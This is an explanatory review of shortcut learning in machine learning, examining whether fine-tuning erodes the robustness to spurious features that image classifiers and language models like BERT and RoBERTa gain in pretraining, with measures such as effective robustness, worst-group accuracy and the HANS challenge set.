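# Whether fine-tuning erodes the robustness to shortcuts that models gain in pretraining

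## Shortcuts, fine-tuning and how robustness is measured

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the correct answer in a model's training data but is not what the task is about. In the usual example, most photographs of cows also show pasture, so an image classifier can do well on them by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. Grass is the shortcut, which researchers also call a "spurious feature". The animal itself is the core feature, because its shape still predicts "cow" when there is no grass.

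Models pretrained on a large, broad dataset often rely on shortcuts less than models trained from scratch on a small one, and they perform better when the data change. Most people who use a pretrained model then fine-tune it on a narrower dataset of their own, which may reduce these advantages.

The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested ClarifAI, a commercial image-recognition service, on photographs of cows. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" and "pasture", each with a confidence of 0.99. For one seaside photograph, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another, the closest label to "cow" was "mammal".

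Ordinary testing misses this kind of failure, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. A network could solve this task by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location, which is the rule this network learned. All three rules score equally well on an in-distribution (ID) test, whose images come from the same source as the training data. Telling them apart requires an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, with data from a different source. When the researchers moved the stars and moons around, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

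### Ways of using a pretrained model

Pretraining is a model's initial, large-scale training on broad data, before it is adapted to a task. The resulting network computes a vector of numbers, called features, from each input. Its last linear layer, called the head, turns these features into a prediction.

Suppose a farming company wants a cow detector and has ten thousand photographs, nearly all taken in pastures. It could fully fine-tune a pretrained model, training all its weights on these photographs. It could use linear probing, which freezes the pretrained features and trains only a linear head on top of them. Or it could use the model zero-shot, without training on its own photographs.

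Zero-shot use needs a suitable model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions on the web. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training pushes the vectors of matching pairs together. CLIP can classify a photograph by encoding a caption for each class ("a photo of a cow", "a photo of a camel") and picking the caption whose vector best matches the image's, as *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) explains. The caption vectors serve as a head that has not been fitted to the company's data.

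*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) reports that full fine-tuning typically achieves higher in-distribution accuracy than both alternatives, which is why people use it.

Suppose a pretrained model recognises cows on beaches better than a model trained from scratch on the pasture photographs, even when the two do equally well on pasture. Testing whether it keeps this advantage after full fine-tuning on the pasture photographs requires comparing the fine-tuned model both with itself before fine-tuning and with models trained from scratch on the same data. Both comparisons are needed because a fine-tuned model can be worse on beaches than it was before and still beat every model trained from scratch.

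### Forgetting and shortcut uptake

Fine-tuning can lower accuracy on beach cows in two ways. The first is forgetting, in which the model loses an ability it gained in pretraining because the weights that handled beach scenes change as it adjusts to pastures. This can happen even if the model doesn't use grass as a cue. The second is shortcut uptake, in which the model comes to rely on grass because grass predicts "cow" in the company's photographs. A model can pick up this shortcut without losing any of its earlier abilities.

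A fall in OOD accuracy could reflect forgetting or uptake of a shortcut. To establish forgetting, one has to measure the ability before and after fine-tuning. Uptake can be shown by changing the ground under the cow and seeing whether the prediction changes, or by changing the fine-tuning data so that grass no longer predicts the label and checking whether the failure disappears.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues work out a simple case in which the two come apart cleanly. They consider logistic regression (a model with only a head, in effect) where the fine-tuning inputs all lie in a subspace W of the full input space. Gradient descent from starting weights w_init, with a suitable learning rate, then converges to

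ŵ = w* + proj(w_init)

Here w* depends only on the fine-tuning data, and proj(w_init) is the component of the starting weights orthogonal to W. If the company's photographs vary in how much grass they show, the data alone determine how much weight the model puts on grass. If all the photographs were taken in daytime, fine-tuning leaves the weights that matter only at night as pretraining set them. So in this model fine-tuning can introduce a shortcut but cannot erase anything outside the range of its data. This guarantee does not hold for deep networks, because full fine-tuning changes their features too, and a change that helps with pasture photographs can also alter the vector for a beach photograph.

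The same researchers then tested the idea on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In one version, they added a colour tint that correlated with the label during fine-tuning but not at test time, which made the tint a shortcut. In another, the test images had random tints that the models had not been trained on. Compared with models trained from scratch, pretrained models that had been fully fine-tuned were clearly more robust to the unfamiliar tints but hardly more robust to the shortcut. This is good evidence that pretraining does not protect a model against a shortcut in its fine-tuning data, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning erodes robustness, because the study compared the fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch, not with the pretrained models before fine-tuning.

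The researchers also varied the fine-tuning data. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, a CLIP model fine-tuned to recognise blond hair was little more robust than models trained from scratch. The researchers then fine-tuned the same CLIP model on 64 images, pairing real portraits with copies in which only the hair colour differed. This model was accurate and much more robust. Both models started from the same weights, so the difference came from the fine-tuning data, as one would expect if the first model had learned a shortcut during fine-tuning.

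### OOD accuracy and effective robustness

The simplest measure of robustness is OOD accuracy, the share of correct answers on data from a different source. Beery and colleagues measured it on photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on images from ten camera locations. Its error rate was 19% on new images from those locations and 41% on images from nine other locations. A biologist can use these figures to estimate how the network will perform at a new camera, but they don't show why it fails. When the researchers cropped each image to the animal, removing most of the background, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at the other locations, so reliance on the background is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

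OOD accuracy also mixes up robustness with being a better model in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The 90% model wins on the shifted test, yet it loses 14 points in the move where the other loses 5. They proposed effective robustness to separate the two things. It is the OOD accuracy of a model f minus the OOD accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy:

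ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

The baseline β comes from plotting many ordinary models, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other. The points fall close to a line, and closer still after a logit transform, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, print the fit for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a second test set collected in the same manner:

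β(x) = logit⁻¹(0.9225 · logit(x) − 0.4896)

An ordinary model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should score about 68.8% on ImageNet-V2. The logit of 0.80 is ln 4, or 1.386. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.279, subtracting 0.4896 leaves 0.789, and converting that back to an accuracy gives 0.688. A model that scored 80% on ImageNet and 72% on ImageNet-V2 would have an effective robustness of 3.2 percentage points.

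Suppose further fine-tuning takes that model to 90% on ImageNet and 82% on ImageNet-V2. Its OOD accuracy has risen by ten points, but the line predicts 82.3% for an ordinary model at 90%, so its effective robustness has fallen from 3.2 points to slightly below zero. Whether fine-tuning reduced robustness here depends on which measure is used. Andreassen and colleagues found that the effective robustness of pretrained models on ImageNet-V2 vanished by the end of fine-tuning, while both accuracies rose. Taori and colleagues recommend also reporting relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes, because a method can raise effective robustness while making a model worse on both tests.

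The measure depends on an accurate baseline. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found strong correlations between ID and OOD accuracy on many datasets, across architectures and training durations, but weaker ones on some artificial image corruptions and on a set of tumour slides from different hospitals. The baseline is a bigger problem for studying shortcuts, because *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that on datasets with spurious correlations the relation stays curved even after a probit transform, which is similar to the logit. Measuring distance from a straight line when the true relation is curved can make an ordinary model look robust or fragile merely because of its position on the curve.

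Five OOD test sets for ImageNet models recur throughout this literature:

- ImageNet-V2 repeats the collection of the original ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as possible.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings, sculptures and cartoons, of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet Sketch replaces the photographs with sketches.
- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's.
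- ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50, a common image network, got wrong.

ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which distorts its baseline. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than the ResNet-50 score near chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rises steeply among better models, so they had to fit the baseline in two pieces.

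### Worst-group accuracy and challenge sets

Worst-group accuracy measures reliance on the shortcut more directly. Researchers sort the test data into groups by label and cue (cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass, camels on sand) and report the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. If 95% of the photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand, a classifier that uses only the ground has an average accuracy of 95% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%, because it misclassifies every cow on sand and every camel on grass.

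This measure requires someone to know about the shortcut beforehand and label every test image for it. The result also depends on how the groups are defined. On FMoW, a benchmark of satellite images, the groups are regions of the world. Models tend to do badly on regions with few training images, so a low score may have nothing to do with a shortcut.

A challenge set contains only examples on which the shortcut fails, such as cows on beaches. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a version in which 90% of the cats in the training data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and the test data reverse the pattern. A model that does very badly on a challenge set but well on matched examples with the usual pattern is very probably using the cue. Without the matched examples the inference is weaker, since the challenge images may be harder. A good score rules out only the shortcut being tested,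 and the model could still be using another, such as the time of day.

### What natural shifts reveal about shortcuts

Most of the evidence on fine-tuning and robustness is OOD accuracy on natural shifts, which are test sets of unmodified data that differ from the training data in source, style, place or time. This measures shortcut use indirectly, because the shortcuts a model has learned may all still work on the shifted data. *Spawrious* (2023) makes this point about FMoW, whose test images are from later years than its training images but do not reverse any spurious correlation found in the training images.

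*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays that used chest tubes as a cue, though doctors insert them after diagnosis. The model may still do very well on images from another hospital, since treated patients there have chest tubes too, but it would fail untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

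*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, and shows that under those conditions ID and OOD accuracy should not rise together in a strong line. Most popular benchmarks do show such a line, so they are poor tests of shortcut use. Effective robustness is defined relative to that line, so it works best on the datasets where shortcuts probably matter least. However, Cohen-Wang and colleagues did find a line on their misleading-tint data, although they drew it through successive stages of a single model's training rather than through many different models.

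A positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy over a whole test set can also hide a subset on which models with better ID accuracy have worse OOD accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset and searched each OOD test set for such a subset. On chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation across models was 0.86 for the full set and −0.60 for a subset of 55,000 images, over three quarters of the total. On Beery's wildlife photographs, they found up to 1,000 such images, about 16% of the test set, and these tended to be infrared night shots or show half-hidden animals.

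An optimiser picked these subsets because they have this property, so the result warrants some scepticism. However, the researchers did check the correlations on models that had played no part in the selection, and random subsets of the same size kept the positive trend. The size of the effect also varies a great deal. On PACS, where models train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and are tested on sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had 250 of the 3,929 images. Identifying the cue responsible for a negative correlation still requires a test built around a particular shortcut.

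## BERT and its successors fine-tuned on sentence inference

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It was trained mostly to fill in gaps in about 16 gigabytes of English text. RoBERTa, a 2019 successor from Facebook, has the same architecture and was trained on about ten times as much text. To apply either model to a task, researchers usually add a new output head to the pretrained network and fine-tune all its weights on labelled examples.

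One such task is natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the first is true, the second must be), contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). For example, the premise "You outwitted me" contradicts the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me". The most widely used training set is MNLI, with about 393,000 pairs.

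### The word-overlap shortcut

In MNLI, a hypothesis that shares most of its words with the premise usually follows from it, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. That rule fails on this pair:

- Premise: The doctor was paid by the actor.
- Hypothesis: The doctor paid the actor.

Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, but the money went the other way. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built HANS, a set of 30,000 test pairs, around cases like this one. It targets three versions of the shortcut:

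- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words, as in the pair above.
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

For each version of the shortcut, HANS also has pairs on which the shortcut gives the right answer, which are the matched examples a challenge set needs. HANS has only two labels, so researchers count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

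### Learning from a few hundred counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned five models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. One had BERT's architecture but random starting weights, to show what the model learns without pretraining. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Model | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
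|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The pretrained models are better on both tests, but higher accuracy on MNLI does not always bring higher accuracy on HANS. ESIM, an older network without this kind of pretraining, reaches 78.1% on MNLI, ten points above BERT without pretraining, but its 49.1% on HANS is no better than that model's score.

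Tu and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain in the fine-tuning data. MNLI has 727 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis is also in the premise and yet the premise does not entail it. These pairs, fewer than one in 500, are counterexamples to the shortcut. To test whether the pretrained models relied on them, the researchers ranked all the non-entailment pairs by how much of the hypothesis appeared in the premise, removed them from the top down, and fine-tuned again. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data (about 25,000 pairs), most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, like the models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. RoBERTa-large remained slightly more robust than the rest.

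Pretraining let these models learn more from the rare pairs that contradict the shortcut, but it did not by itself protect them from the shortcut. The model without pretraining saw the same 727 pairs and learned nothing from them that helped on HANS.

Longer fine-tuning also made BERT-base more robust. Its MNLI accuracy stopped improving after about three epochs (passes through the training data), but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. The counterexamples are harder to fit, and their training loss took more than 15 epochs to get near zero. Earlier work had stopped after a few epochs and reported 53.8% on HANS for the same model. Anyone who chose when to stop by MNLI accuracy would have missed the later gains on HANS.

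Pretraining doesn't always help. Tu and colleagues also tested paraphrase detection using QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora. Models can learn a shortcut from QQP, which is to assume that two questions with the same words mean the same thing. The challenge set, PAWS, contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" BERT-base scored 36.1% on PAWS, below the 40.6% of the model without pretraining. The researchers think these counterexamples are harder to learn from. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS. When the researchers fine-tuned models directly on 11,990 examples from each set, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS.

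Training on several related datasets at once raised BERT-base's accuracy on PAWS to 45.9%. This gain also depended on the counterexamples. When the researchers removed the 228 QQP pairs with identical words but different meanings, accuracy fell to 38.2%, whereas removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

### Fine-tuning again on the hard examples

If counterexamples are what a pretrained model needs, one remedy is to give it more practice on them. The difficulty is finding them without already knowing the shortcut. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, do this by training a much weaker model first. A training example is "forgettable" if the weak model classifies it correctly at some point and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right. (The word describes training examples here, and has nothing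 to do with forgetting what a model learned in pretraining.)

Their weakest model averages the word vectors of each sentence, so it cannot use word order. With this model, they identified 63,390 forgettable examples in MNLI. In the full training set, sentence pairs labelled "entailment" share more words than other pairs, with an average overlap of 0.33 against 0.22. Among the forgettable examples, entailment pairs share fewer words than other pairs, with an average overlap of 0.26 against 0.30. The forgettable examples therefore include many of the pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails, although the selection procedure does not look for word overlap.

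The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on all of MNLI for three epochs, then for three more on only the forgettable examples, with a smaller learning rate. HANS accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, and MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. When the second round used 63,390 random examples instead, HANS accuracy was 63.6%, so extra training alone does not explain most of the gain. On PAWS, the same method raised accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8%, while QQP accuracy fell by about two points. The first round is necessary, because models trained only on the forgettable examples did poorly.

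### A hundred runs from the same pretrained weights

The runs behind these averages differ widely. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same data for three epochs. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the head and the order of the training examples.

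On MNLI, the 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. Even on very simple pairs in which the subject and object change places ("The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor"), the worst model got none right and the best got 66%.

Accuracy varied less on other parts of HANS because nearly every model failed. Mean accuracy was 5% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs and 13% on the constituent pairs. On non-entailed passives, such as the doctor and actor example above, no run exceeded 4%. Where the shortcut gives the right answer, mean accuracy was 96% to 99%. With the six categories weighted equally, the average HANS score is about 57%, which obscures the failures on non-entailed pairs.

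A run that scored 5% and one that scored 55% started from identical pretrained weights, so what BERT learned in pretraining allowed both outcomes and cannot explain the difference. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many local minima, points where no small change in the weights reduces the training error, and that which one a run ends in is close to arbitrary. Comparing two fine-tuning methods by one run each therefore shows very little. Even in Tu and colleagues' averages over five runs, BERT-base's HANS score had a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

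Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the same 100 models and asked how their final weights relate to each other. They drew a straight line between the weights of two models, θ_A and θ_B, and measured the MNLI loss at points along it:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

If the loss stays low all the way, the two models lie in the same basin, a connected valley of good solutions. If it rises in the middle, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier is the largest gap between the actual loss on the line and the loss one would get by interpolating between the two ends:

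barrier(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [ L(θ_α) − (αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)) ]

The researchers compared the five models that did best on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs with the five that did worst. Models within each set were well connected to each other, but barriers separated the two sets. When the researchers grouped all the models by the barriers between them, they got two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster behave as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words. Models in the larger one are sensitive to syntax and do better on lexical overlap, but they tend to adopt the constituent shortcut instead.

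The models were grouped using only their MNLI loss, so ordinary data contained information about which shortcut a model uses, even though the models' MNLI accuracies were nearly equal. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the split by HANS score and the split by basin as essentially equivalent, but Juneja and colleagues themselves found a continuous relation, in which models in the better cluster near the boundary behave a little more like those in the worse one.

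They also followed models through fine-tuning on QQP and found similar clusters. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the better cluster, while those near the centre of the worse one moved further into it. Longer training can therefore help some runs but not others. Averaging the weights of fine-tuned models works well for image classifiers but has worked less well for text, possibly because the average can land on a barrier.

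### How much pretraining it takes to prefer syntax

Even if pretraining leaves several solutions open, it could make some of them more likely. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter* by pretraining RoBERTa models from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, with three models for each amount. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

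They then fine-tuned each model on 20 classification tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. Either feature was enough to classify the training sentences correctly. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while the negative sentences had neither. The test sentences had only one of the two features, for example an "-ing" main verb but no "the". The score runs from 1, if the model consistently follows the grammatical feature, to −1, if it consistently follows the surface feature.

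The researchers first checked that each model could learn each feature when it was the only one available. Most models could, including most of those with little pretraining. But in the ambiguous tasks, every model pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly chose the surface cue. Only RoBERTa-base chose the grammatical feature with any regularity, and it still chose the surface cue much of the time. The models needed far less pretraining text to represent a grammatical feature than to prefer it.

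The next experiment connects this with Tu and colleagues' counterexamples. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones in which the grammatical rule held and the surface rule failed:

- The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to grammar somewhere between 0.1% and 0.3%.
- Those with 10 or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%.
- Those with 1 million words never fully switched.
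- RoBERTa-base was already partway through the switch with no counterexamples. On one task it needed only 10 in 10,000.

Models with more pretraining therefore needed fewer counterexamples to avoid the shortcut. The size of the effect also depends on the cue. Most models ignored sentence length even with no counterexamples, but strongly preferred to classify by whether a sentence was in title case.

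These results call for caution because the sentences came from templates and the features are simple, whereas inference depends on syntax, word meaning and knowledge of the world together. RoBERTa-base also differs from the smaller models in more than the amount of training text. It was the largest network in the comparison, and its training text included news and web pages as well as Wikipedia and books. The steady trend across the other four amounts is harder to attribute to such differences, although network size varied there too.

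### Before and after fine-tuning on a small sample

None of the studies described so far tested the same model on inference before fine-tuning. BERT with a new, random head can't do the task until it has trained on some examples. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by turning each pair into a sentence with a gap, such as "The managers near the scientist resigned? ____ the scientist resigned", and comparing the probabilities of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" in the gap. RoBERTa learned to fill gaps in pretraining, so it can do this zero-shot and can then be fine-tuned without a new head.

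They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 16 to 512 examples per label. Except in the zero-shot row, the figures below are medians over five random samples, each with 512 examples per label (1,536 pairs).

| RoBERTa-large | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 84.3% | 54.8% |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty for leaving the pretrained weights | 82.7% | 60.2% |
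| Fine-tuned with the first 18 layers frozen | 76.5% | 61.6% |
| Fine-tuned with a new head and no gap | 81.4% | 52.6% |

As the sample grew, accuracy rose on the HANS pairs where the shortcut works and fell on those where it fails. Median accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs dropped below 10%. The pattern was the same with three other prompt wordings and with BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base.

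The penalty works by adding the squared distance from the starting weights to the training loss:

L = α · L_task + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σ (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i is a weight during fine-tuning, θ_i* is its pretrained value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor α grows during training, so the penalty keeps the weights close to their pretrained values at first, and later updates mostly serve the task. The method recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS but lowered the MNLI score by 1.6 points. It helped most with about 32 examples per label. Freezing the first 18 layers did as well on HANS but lowered the MNLI score much more, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a challenge set with scrambled sentences.

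Utama and colleagues also checked whether the harm came from taking too many training steps. They fine-tuned on 32 examples per label for 10 to 50 epochs and on 512 per label for one to nine. In both cases the model adopted the shortcut in the first epochs and kept using it. For the same number of steps, the smaller sample did less harm. They attribute this to the larger sample containing more pairs that favour the shortcut.

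### Lost ability or easier learning

Utama and colleagues interpret their result as forgetting. The same model's score clearly fell between two measurements, and the zero-shot score can't come from always answering "no", because a constant answer scores only 50% on HANS. But the zero-shot model was only 12.6 points above chance on HANS and got barely half of MNLI right, so it would have been of little use for the task.

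The other reading is that pretraining makes the robust solution easier to reach, and the fine-tuning data determine whether the model reaches it. This explains why Tu and colleagues' models fell to chance when counterexamples were removed, and why Warstadt and colleagues' models needed fewer counterexamples after more pretraining. It also fits RoBERTa-large's scores on HANS, which would be puzzling if fine-tuning simply destroyed robustness. The model scores 62.6% before fine-tuning and 54.8% after 1,536 examples, but 77.1% in Tu and colleagues' experiment, after fine-tuning on all of MNLI.

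The counterexamples probably account for much of that difference. A random sample of 1,536 pairs, with equal numbers for each label, will include about three of the 727 pairs with complete overlap and no entailment. That is very little evidence against a rule that works on almost all the other pairs. The two experiments also differ in their training procedures, but the new head that Tu and colleagues used did no better in Utama's small-sample test, and training for more epochs on the small sample didn't help either.

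The second reading fits more of the evidence, but not all of it. If pretraining only made learning easier, the zero-shot model should have done no better than one fine-tuned on 1,536 examples. It did better, so pretraining gave the model some usable sensitivity to word order, and fine-tuning on a small sample stopped it from using that sensitivity.

The effect of the penalty doesn't show whether fine-tuning erased that sensitivity or only gave word overlap more influence, because keeping the weights near their starting values would both protect an old ability and slow the learning of a new cue. Warstadt and colleagues' models relied on surface cues even when they could represent the grammatical ones, so a model can fail in this way without having lost anything. Establishing erasure would require looking for the syntactic information inside the fine-tuned model and finding it missing.

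### HANS in recent work

HANS is still in use, though mostly on older models. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) built an automatic search for shortcuts in text classifiers and ran it on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base after fine-tuning on MNLI. A language model proposes cues and writes a short program to detect each one. After statistical checks, the search then edits each cue out of real examples while keeping their meaning, and measures whether the classifier's prediction changes.

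The search rediscovered word overlap and also found cues for contradiction that affected BERT but not RoBERTa, even though both had trained on the same data. When the researchers used the cues from the search to debias the fine-tuned models, HANS accuracy rose by up to 12.58 points.

*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) fine-tuned a larger model, Meta's Llama-2-7B (2023, seven billion weights), on MNLI and used HANS to test whether it had the same blind spot. Both studies tested models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, which people mostly use by giving instructions rather than by fine-tuning them on MNLI. A HANS score for one of those newer models would be more comparable to Utama's zero-shot figure than to a test of what fine-tuning does.

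## Image classifiers tracked epoch by epoch during fine-tuning

Researchers usually test fine-tuned models only at the end of training. Andreassen and colleagues tested image classifiers after every epoch, which shows when a pretrained model's advantage over ordinary models appears and disappears.

Their main models were Google's Big Transfer (BiT) networks, which come in several sizes and were pretrained on one of three datasets:

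- ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-21k, the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images.
- JFT, a Google-internal set of about 300 million images.

The researchers then trained these models on either CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, or ImageNet. The OOD test for CIFAR-10 was CIFAR-10.1, a later re-collection of its test set, and the OOD tests for ImageNet were ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The researchers also trained networks of the same architectures from random weights, and fine-tuned six smaller networks pretrained on ImageNet, such as AlexNet and ResNet-50.

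For the pretrained BiT models, the researchers trained only the head and left the features frozen. They call this fine-tuning, but it is linear probing. They tried both linear probing and training the whole network on the six smaller networks. Training the whole network gave higher final accuracy but about the same effective robustness.

### A rise and a fall

In nearly every pretrained model, effective robustness (the OOD accuracy above what an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would get) started near zero, peaked partway through fine-tuning, and then fell. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 it had mostly vanished by the end. Networks trained from random weights had almost none at any point. This pattern did not depend on the learning rate, the loss function or the architecture.

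ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising while effective robustness fell, because the baseline was rising faster than OOD accuracy. For the ImageNet-V2 fit, the slope of the baseline β at an ID accuracy of x is

β′(x) = 0.9225 · β(x)(1 − β(x)) / (x(1 − x))

At an ImageNet accuracy of 80%, the slope is about 1.24, so a model that gains one point on both tests loses about a quarter of a point of effective robustness.

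The same arithmetic produces part of the peak. By the published fit, an ideal model that always scored the same on both test sets would have an effective robustness of 12.0 points at 50% accuracy, 13.0 points at 64% and 7.7 points at 90%. To correct for this, Andreassen and colleagues replotted their results as a share of the gap between the baseline and this ideal. The peak disappeared, leaving a curve that declined slowly for most of training. So the early rise is largely an artefact of the measure, but the later decline is not.

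A model can also have effective robustness for uninteresting reasons. A classifier that used an ordinary 80% model on half the images and guessed at random on the rest would score about 40% on ImageNet and 34% on ImageNet-V2. The baseline predicts just under 30% on ImageNet-V2 for a model with that ImageNet accuracy, so the classifier would have nearly five points of effective robustness despite being worse than the ordinary model on both tests. Effective robustness at low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model would be useful under a distribution shift.

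Changing the definition of robustness can reverse the trend. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained small vision transformers to copy the attention maps of a pretrained teacher and measured robustness as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. This ratio rose with the epoch at which training stopped (a correlation of 0.978 over fifteen runs). When Ponnock recomputed robustness as a distance from a baseline, the trend was negative. These models were not fine-tuned in the usual sense, but the disagreement between definitions would also apply to fine-tuned models.

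### What makes the peak higher

Several of the comparisons made by Andreassen and colleagues bear on where the robustness comes from.

When the researchers pretrained models on random fractions of JFT, the peak on CIFAR-10.1 rose with the amount of data up to about 32 million images, then levelled off. They suspect this happened because every model had the same number of pretraining steps, so the largest datasets were underused. Broader datasets also gave higher peaks, with JFT generally ahead of ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-21k ahead of ImageNet. The exception was the smallest BiT network, which did best when pretrained on ImageNet, and the researchers could not explain why. Larger networks had higher peaks too.

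The study compared two versions of BiT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, one of which had further training on the narrower, 1,000-class ImageNet. When the researchers then trained both on CIFAR-10, the version with the extra stage had a peak robustness about one point lower. They trained only new heads on CIFAR-10, so the difference must lie in the features. This is the most direct sign in the study that fine-tuning can do lasting harm to what a model learned in pretraining, though the effect is small.

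Effective robustness also depended on the fine-tuning data. The researchers ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by difficulty and trained a small network on the 5,000 easiest, the 5,000 hardest or 5,000 random ones. The hardest images gave the highest effective robustness, even when the network started from random weights, but they also gave lower ID accuracy than random images. One possible reason for the higher robustness is that CIFAR-10.1 has more hard images than CIFAR-10, so hard training images are more like the test set.

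Some robustness also survived, depending on the test. After training on ImageNet, the largest JFT-pretrained BiT model had no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 but still had some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, where its accuracy was about 60%. ImageNet-V2 is the closest of the three to ImageNet, and the researchers do not know why its result differs.

### Images that only the robust models get right

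A model at its peak also makes different mistakes from ordinary models. Andreassen and colleagues measured this with the dominance probability, the share of images that the less accurate of two models gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. Ordinary ImageNet models have low dominance probabilities, so a better model gets right most of the images a worse one does, plus some harder ones. The BiT model had a much higher dominance probability at its peak, but it fell back to the ordinary range by the end of training.

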